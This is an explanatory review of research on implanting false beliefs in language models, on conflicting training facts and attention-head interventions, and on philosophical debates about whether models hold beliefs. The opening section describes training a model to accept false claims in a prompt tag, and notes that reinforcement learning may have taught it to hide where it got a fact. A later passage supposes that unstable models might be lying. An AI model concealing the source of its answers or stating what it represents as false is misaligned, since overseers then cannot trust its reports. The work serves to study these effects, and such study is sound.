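Prompted claims were easy to dislodge in these experiments, but training can make a model rely on them more. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any claim inside a special tag in its prompt. Each training example put a claim in the tag, followed by a synthetic document that took it for granted. The training loss covered only the document, so the model learned to write as if the tagged claim were true. The researchers also included true claims, so that the model wouldn't associate the tag with falsehood, and ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag.

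The tests used facts that the models hadn't seen in training. An answer counted only if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. The figure rose to 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000. After training with 1,000 or more facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B used the tagged fact in about 90% of its answers, but at most 20% of its answers used the fact without citing the prompt. Most of its answers therefore look more like following an instruction than relying on something it had learned.

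To check for signs that the model still treated the facts as false, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation in a middle layer is pushing the model towards. They counted words such as "wrong", "false" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese, among the top ten at the point where the model had just read the whole fact:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Fact in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
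|---|---|---|
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | true | 0.010 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | false | 0.013 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | that claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | a different false claim | 0.324 |

The original model's activations differ clearly between true and false claims in the prompt. Since the sentence is in the prompt, the model can compare it with what it has learned, as in the small transformer. After document training on one false claim, that claim no longer produces the falsity words, but other false claims still do.

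The low score for the model trained on tagged facts is harder to interpret. When the researchers put other false statements in the prompt without the tag, the falsity count fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones, so part of the drop is unrelated to the tag. The trained model also kept only 47% of false facts through two rounds of push-back, and the falsity count did not predict which ones. So a model can have few signs of doubt in its activations and still drop a claim when a user objects.

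Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt, even in the written reasoning. This improved several scores, but it may have taught the model to hide where it got the fact. They acknowledge that this makes the scores harder to trust.

Training a model on documents about one false claim can also make it more likely to treat unrelated invented things as real. The researchers asked models whether invented entities, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave these entities an average probability of 0.8% of being real. The average was 34% across 25 models, each trained on documents about one false claim, and 12% for the model trained on tagged facts. All the models still recognised real entities.

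### What happens when training texts disagree?

An implanted claim usually competes with an older fact. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied a simpler conflict, in which neither version was older. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half the people had two biographies that were identical except for one detail, such as the university the person attended. The universities had random names. They trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on all the biographies, and matching "clean" models without the second versions.

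For about half the people with conflicting biographies, the models gave the answer from the second biography. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the conflicted and clean models became more certain of an answer at the same rate until about layer 40. After that, the clean model kept becoming more certain, while the conflicted model became less certain as the rival answer gained probability. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last few layers.

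The researchers next tried to switch the models from the second answer to the first. For each question, they found the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the first answer and multiplied their output by five. This succeeded in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. With real conflicts, such as facts that have changed over time or that people dispute, it succeeded in only 48% to 78%. Fewer heads supported only one of the answers in real conflicts, perhaps because the models had already been trained on both answers in many other contexts.

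If models had a general mechanism for settling conflicts, the same attention heads should matter for many facts. Pham and colleagues looked for heads that were important in at least half of the conflicts and replaced their activations with those from the clean model. This changed the answer in only 5% to 52% of the artificial cases and 3% to 29% of the real ones. They suggest that each version of a fact has its own circuit, and that whichever circuit the prompt activates more strongly determines the answer. However, they studied only attention heads, and MLP layers may hold much of what those heads read. Their search was also too coarse to rule out a common mechanism.

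If they are right, a model can keep both versions of a fact without marking either as false. In this experiment, the model had no basis for marking one as false, because each version appeared in one biography and nothing else in training supported either. The model trained on the false baking temperature may also have kept both versions, since it could still mention 350°F after training on documents that gave 450°F.

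### Could someone find and remove the false claims?

Since the weights contain no list of claims, anyone trying to remove false ones would have to write candidate claims and run each through the model. A truth probe could then sort them, but it would label many plausible falsehoods as true, including most of the recent events that Slocum and colleagues implanted. It might also reject surprising true claims. When it did catch a false claim, current removal methods would probably delete too little or damage other facts.

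A more practical approach is to establish from outside evidence that a particular claim is false, then train the model on documents that correct it. This can change how the model answers and reasons, but the model may also retain the older claim, which some prompts can still bring out.

The stricter probe's success with less plausible claims shows that they are detectably unusual. To show that the model marks them as false, researchers would have to separate falsity from strangeness. They could implant surprising truths and dull falsehoods, using documents written in the same tone. The probe should pick out the dull falsehoods if it detects falsity, and the surprising truths if it detects strangeness. Researchers could also take a model that wavers about a claim, such as the one with the false law of gravity, and remove the signal from its activations. If the model then stopped criticising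 the claim, the signal would be part of how the model marks the claim as false.

Even if a model marked falsehoods in this way, it could mark only those that conflict with something else it had learned. If it had no other information about Indonesia's application to BRICS, it would have no basis for marking the false report.

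## Do language models have beliefs or propositional memories?

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but answers "false" when asked whether the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true or false. It does both reliably, across many wordings. Does this model believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia? The case is invented but realistic, since Elhelo and colleagues found that a fact can be available for one kind of question and not for another.

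Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes views ranging from eliminativism, which denies that they do, to realism, which holds that they literally do.

### Reasons to say that the model has no belief

The two answers do not seem to come from one lasting state, because a single record of Australia's capital should have led the model to answer "true". An eliminativist who accepts the 1990 argument concludes that the model is disposed to produce "Canberra" after some prompts and "false" after others, and that there is no further fact about what it believes.

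The two answers alone don't establish this, because a model with a single record but a faulty procedure for judging statements would give the same answers. Eliminativism would be hard to defend if researchers found a part of the model whose removal stopped the model from using the fact about Canberra at all, but didn't affect its use of the fact about New Zealand's capital.

For other sceptics, it doesn't matter whether the answers agree. Some hold that attributing beliefs to a language model is a category error, which people make because they readily see human qualities in machines. Millière and Buckner trace this view to Bender and colleagues. A milder version, fictionalism, allows people to talk as if models had beliefs because it makes conversation easier. For a fictionalist, the Canberra case is like a novel that contradicts itself about a character's age, with no underlying fact to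 discover. To make either view testable, its defenders have to say what models lack. Common suggestions are consciousness, concepts and understanding, some of which are much harder to test for than others.

### Beliefs that earn their place by predicting

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it successfully predicts its behaviour, which is a form of interpretationism. An interpretationist would want to see much more of a language model's behaviour than two answers before deciding whether it has a belief.

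Suppose we give the model 20 tasks that depend on the capital of Australia, such as planning a visit to its parliament or addressing a letter to an embassy there. If the model relies on Canberra in 18 of them, assuming that it believes Canberra is the capital predicts its behaviour in 90% of the tasks and gives us a reasonable expectation about the next one. The interpretationist can then say that the model has the belief but makes mistakes with true-or-false statements. If it relies on Canberra in only ten, the assumption predicts no better than a coin toss, and the model has no definite belief about the capital.

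This method needs some assumption about what the model is trying to do. A model playing a contrary character might say "false" because it believed the statement. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, points out that we can make sense of any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. He concludes that attributions are only useful if we measure them against what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. So the interpretationist's claim fails if crediting the model with the belief predicts its behaviour on new tasks no better than a list of its past prompts and answers.

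Cappelen and Dever, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, defend the bolder view that chatbots have beliefs and intentions. They argue that people ordinarily and reliably say chatbots answer questions, which is a good initial reason to think they do. Answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so there is also reason to think chatbots have those. But in the Canberra example the model answered both questions, so by the same reasoning it has two conflicting beliefs. That is possible, since people sometimes have conflicting beliefs too, but it doesn't help predict which city the model will rely on next.

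### Representations and stable action

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think models do have internal states that represent the world. They go through the main philosophical theories of representation. Depending on the theory, an internal state must carry information about something, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from a selection process such as training.

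One of their main examples is a transformer that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. In follow-up experiments, researchers altered the activations to change the colour of a square, and the model produced moves that suited the altered board.

A system can have an accurate representation and still use it badly. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of someone who has a good map of Toronto but reliably goes the wrong way because they align its compass backwards. Similarly, the model could represent Canberra as Australia's capital and misuse that representation whenever it judges a statement.

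Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about whether language models act on beliefs and desires. Coding agents, which are language models that write and test software over many steps, make plans and revise them when a test fails. It is natural to explain this by what the agent believes about the code and what it wants to achieve. But the user sets the goal, each session usually starts without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's tendencies come from several kinds of training and instruction that may not add up to one set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is that a small change to a prompt can greatly change what a model does.

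A model may name Canberra as Australia's capital but reject the statement that it is, which is a small example of this instability. One of two suggested replies is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, so the agent that names Canberra and the agent that rejects the statement would each be consistent. This doesn't help if the model gives both answers in one conversation. It also has the odd consequence for memory that beliefs would last only as long as a session. The weights would hold no beliefs of their own, only the means of producing agents that have them.

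The other reply is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. For this to be plausible in the Canberra example, someone would have to explain why answering "false" would please a user who asked a neutral quiz question. Evidence that the model's activations still favoured "true" as it answered would also help.

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider an objection that bears on parametric memory. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to strong evidence, and a model's weights are frozen after training. They reply that a model can still respond to evidence in its context window, so its temporary representations might pass Helton's test, but they accept that the lasting ones in the weights might not. If Helton is right, a model could believe that Canberra is Australia's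 capital while it is reading an atlas entry, but what it retained from training would not be a belief.

They would therefore say that the model very likely represents something about Canberra, and that whether it has a belief depends on whether this representation guides its behaviour across different prompts. They expect those who define beliefs by their inner role to settle this more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

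### Four standards for an inner belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets out what researchers should look for when they inspect a model. The table shows how each standard applies to the Canberra case.

| Standard | What it requires of a representation | A test for Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is usually right where we would expect the model to be right. | Does it mark "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true? |
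| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together. | Does it mark "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as false? |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects. | Does the same probe also work for chemistry? |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output. | Does changing it turn the model's "false" into "true"? |

Representations can be coherent and uniform to different degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence alone too easy to satisfy, because they expect many structures inside a model to be roughly coherent without having anything to do with belief. They also ask for uniformity because a representation that works the same way across subjects would let researchers discover what a model believes about subjects they haven't tested.

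Suppose researchers have a probe that does well on all four standards for most statements. They apply it to the sentence about Canberra twice, once after the model has written the sentence in reply to an open question, and once when a user has asked whether it is true. The same outward behaviour could go with several results:

- The probe reads "true" both times. The model represents the fact as true but doesn't use this when it judges the statement.
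- The probe reads "true" the first time and "false" the second. The representation may well guide both answers, but its verdicts don't cohere.
- The probe reads "false" both times. The model produced "Canberra" without representing the sentence as true, perhaps through an association between the two names.

The first result comes closest to a belief, since the model fails only in using the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein don't think any existing method has found a representation that meets their standards, so for now they would have to leave open whether this one is a belief.

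These standards would look too strict if a model behaved consistently in every respect but researchers found no uniform representation of truth in it. An interpretationist would still say that model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that their requirements, especially uniformity, depart from some popular accounts of belief, including those that don't require internal representations.

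### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a representation could meet all four standards and still not be a belief. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose. A treasurer might plan next year's budget on the assumption that a grant will fall through, without believing that it will. Like a belief, her assumption guides what she does and has to fit with her other assumptions. But she would drop it if less were at stake, whereas beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts.

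A probe that separates true sentences from false ones in a single setting can't distinguish these. It also can't easily detect what philosophers call fragmented belief, in which different contexts bring out different beliefs in the same person.

Friedman and Duede would therefore test the Canberra case under varied circumstances rather than decide it from two answers and a probe. They suggest changing the model's training or standing instructions, the wording and purpose of the prompt, the tools it can use, and the earlier text in its context window. If the model answers "false" only when told that it will lose points for wrongly answering "true", it looks as though it was merely accepting that the statement is false. If it answers "false" in every true-or-false quiz, whatever the stakes, fragmented belief is a better description.

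They take the general lesson from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to sense their surroundings. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, but they had to watch the fish hunt to realise that such signals mostly come from other fish and that prey produce much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

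This is a fair criticism of probes that researchers have tried in only one setting, and earlier sections described probes whose readings changed with the instructions in the prompt. It is less convincing as a criticism of internal methods in general, since researchers can vary the stakes while recording activations. Friedman and Duede say that designing the data for this would be a research project in itself, which is a practical difficulty. They would have to concede more if an internal measure found in one setting predicted a model's answers in quite new settings better than the model's past behaviour did.

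They also think we can answer many practical questions, such as when to trust a model, from its behaviour without deciding whether it has beliefs. But behavioural evidence is limited too, because two systems can give identical answers for different reasons.

### Tacit knowledge

A network that correctly labels pictures of cats and dogs might identify cats by their pointy ears or by their slit pupils. If the two features always occur together in the pictures, we can't tell from the network's answers which one it uses. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that we need a notion of knowledge that is partly about what happens inside a network but doesn't require an explicit entry, such as a line in a database. She takes this notion from the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge.

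Davies sets three conditions. *Semantic description* requires the system's inputs and outputs to have meaning, as text does. *Causal systematicity* requires that when several inputs concern the same fact, one part of the system, which he calls a causal common factor, helps produce all the answers. *Syntactic structure* requires those inputs to share some property that directs them to this part.

Davies thought that networks with distributed storage fail the last condition, because a word's activation pattern changes with its context, as in Smolensky's coffee example. Budding replies that an identical property isn't necessary, because a transformer gives similar inputs similar vectors, and these tend to lead to similar processing.

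Her evidence for a common factor is that ROME's edits usually carried over to rewordings and left most other answers unchanged. She calls this evidence preliminary and mentions Hase and colleagues' doubts about tracing. An edit could also create a common factor itself, by adding a strong new association to a model that previously had several separate routes to the answer. Carrying over to rewordings would then be a feature of the edit, not of the memory that training produced.

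Whether the Canberra model has tacit knowledge depends on which inputs we group together. If we consider only rewordings of the open question, the model's answers may well have a common factor. If we add the true-or-false statement, the conflicting answers suggest that there isn't one, though a single factor could still feed a later step that goes wrong. Researchers could check by altering the factor until the model answers "Sydney" to the open question. If its true-or-false answers about Canberra and Sydney stay the same, the factor isn't common to both tasks. Elhelo and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would often happen. The model would then have tacit knowledge of how to answer one kind of question about Australia's capital, which is less than knowing that Canberra is the capital.

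Budding doesn't insist that this is knowledge in the full sense. People usually think that knowing the capital of France requires a belief and some idea of what France and capitals are. She also mentions the view that tacit knowledge is available only in particular circumstances, while beliefs can serve many purposes. On that view, whatever makes the model output "Canberra" resembles tacit knowledge more than belief.

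### Logging a model's attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers wants to keep the terms "belief" and "desire" but loosen the requirements for applying them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. He argues that identifying the active concepts isn't enough, because the concepts of killing and of humans are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Even identifying the complete proposition leaves open whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

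Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a program that would list a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move. Active judgements would be in a network's activations, while lasting beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in its weights.

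One obstacle to logging a model's beliefs is that there may be infinitely many. Anyone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia arguably also believes that Canberra is the capital or it is raining, and the same goes for any other sentence after "or". A log could avoid this by recording only active judgements, or by answering queries about particular propositions.

A deeper obstacle is that nobody has a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Most theories appeal to what the state carries information about, what the system uses it for, or both. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and theories based on use often leave several interpretations open.

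The available tools are also limited. Causal tracing and most probes can only test propositions that a researcher has thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders can list features without this guidance, but the features mostly correspond to concepts. Finding both "Australia" and "hot" on the list doesn't show whether the model has judged that Australia is hot. Some newer probes can detect which person goes with which country in a simple story, and so recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only propositions of the kinds researchers have specified. A model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, but it can be an inaccurate or incomplete account of what led to the answer.

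Chalmers treats answers that depend on the prompt as different judgements made at different times. The Canberra model would therefore judge that Canberra is the capital when asked the open question, judge that it isn't when given the statement, and have no stable belief either way. He compares this to "in-between believing", the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's term for cases where a person may lack a definite belief but have something like a belief relative to a context.

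This describes the case well but comes close to eliminativism. If the log needs a separate entry for each kind of question, it starts to resemble the eliminativist's list of dispositions. Chalmers can answer that the entries still help people understand why the model acts as it does, even if a purely computational description would predict its behaviour more accurately. His proposal would fail if, in practice, the entries explained nothing that the computational description left unclear.

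He avoids the dispute about whether machines have minds by talking about "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has, because it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. So showing that a language model has attitudes in this sense is very little evidence about whether it has beliefs of the kind people have.

### People are inconsistent too

People would also do badly if having a belief required consistent answers to every question about it. Someone who correctly calls Canberra Australia's capital in conversation may mark that statement false in a timed quiz because Sydney came to mind first. Human recall depends on the cue too, yet we don't conclude that this person has no beliefs about Australia's capital, so it seems unfair to conclude that about a model. Chalmers makes a similar point about wrong answers in general, since people also give many of them.

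A defender of the 1990 argument can reply that it required a belief to be a state that someone can lose, gain or use by itself, and never required consistent answers. Someone can have such a state and still lapse in a quiz, just as Inspector Clouseau could have a belief and fail to use it. If people also turned out to store the same fact separately for different kinds of question, Ramsey and colleagues would conclude that people don't have beliefs as common sense understands them, not that models do.

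The defender might add that people correct themselves. If we remind the quiz-taker of what she said earlier, she will probably change her answer, and she may well get it right next week. A model can also correct itself when both answers are in its context window, but its weights stay the same, so it will answer "false" again in the next conversation. This difference concerns learning more than belief. A person with amnesia who can't form new memories would also repeat the mistake, but we wouldn't conclude that he had lost his existing beliefs.

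The first reply is the better one. The comparison with people shows that inconsistent answers are weak evidence against belief, in models or in people, but it doesn't show that a single state lies behind a model's answers. We ordinarily assume that people have such a state, and nobody can switch off small groups of a person's neurons to check. Researchers can run that experiment on models, and their results so far count against a single record without ruling one out.

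### What more evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about predictions that experiments could prove wrong. Budding's account, applied to the whole proposition, implies that one intervention should change the model's answers to both kinds of question, while an eliminativist would expect it not to. If unstable models are lying, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest they may be, their activations should favour "true" when they output "false". Friedman and Duede doubt that an internal measure from one setting will predict behaviour well in others.

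Suppose the experiments are finished and show that separate groups of components produce the model's two answers, that no shared record feeds them, and that the model relies on Canberra in 18 of our 20 tasks. An interpretationist will say that the model believes Canberra is the capital, because attributing that belief to it predicts most of what it does. An eliminativist will say that it doesn't, because no single state is responsible for that behavior. They now expect the same result from any experiment, so they disagree only about what "belief" means. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief and that disputes over which is the real one are at least partly verbal. Egan's disagreement with Ramsey and colleagues is similarly about how much the ordinary meaning of "belief" includes.

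The choice of word can still have consequences. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some philosophers think whether a being can be harmed depends on whether it has desires, and many theories link desires to beliefs. But if something important depends on the answer, it is better to ask whether the property that matters is a single inner state, a reliable pattern of behaviour or conscious experience.

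"Propositional memory" is ambiguous in the same way. If it means information from training that the model can use to name Canberra, the model has a propositional memory. If it means a single lasting state that the model draws on whenever it uses the fact, the model in the situation just described has none, even though it gets the capital right in nearly every task.
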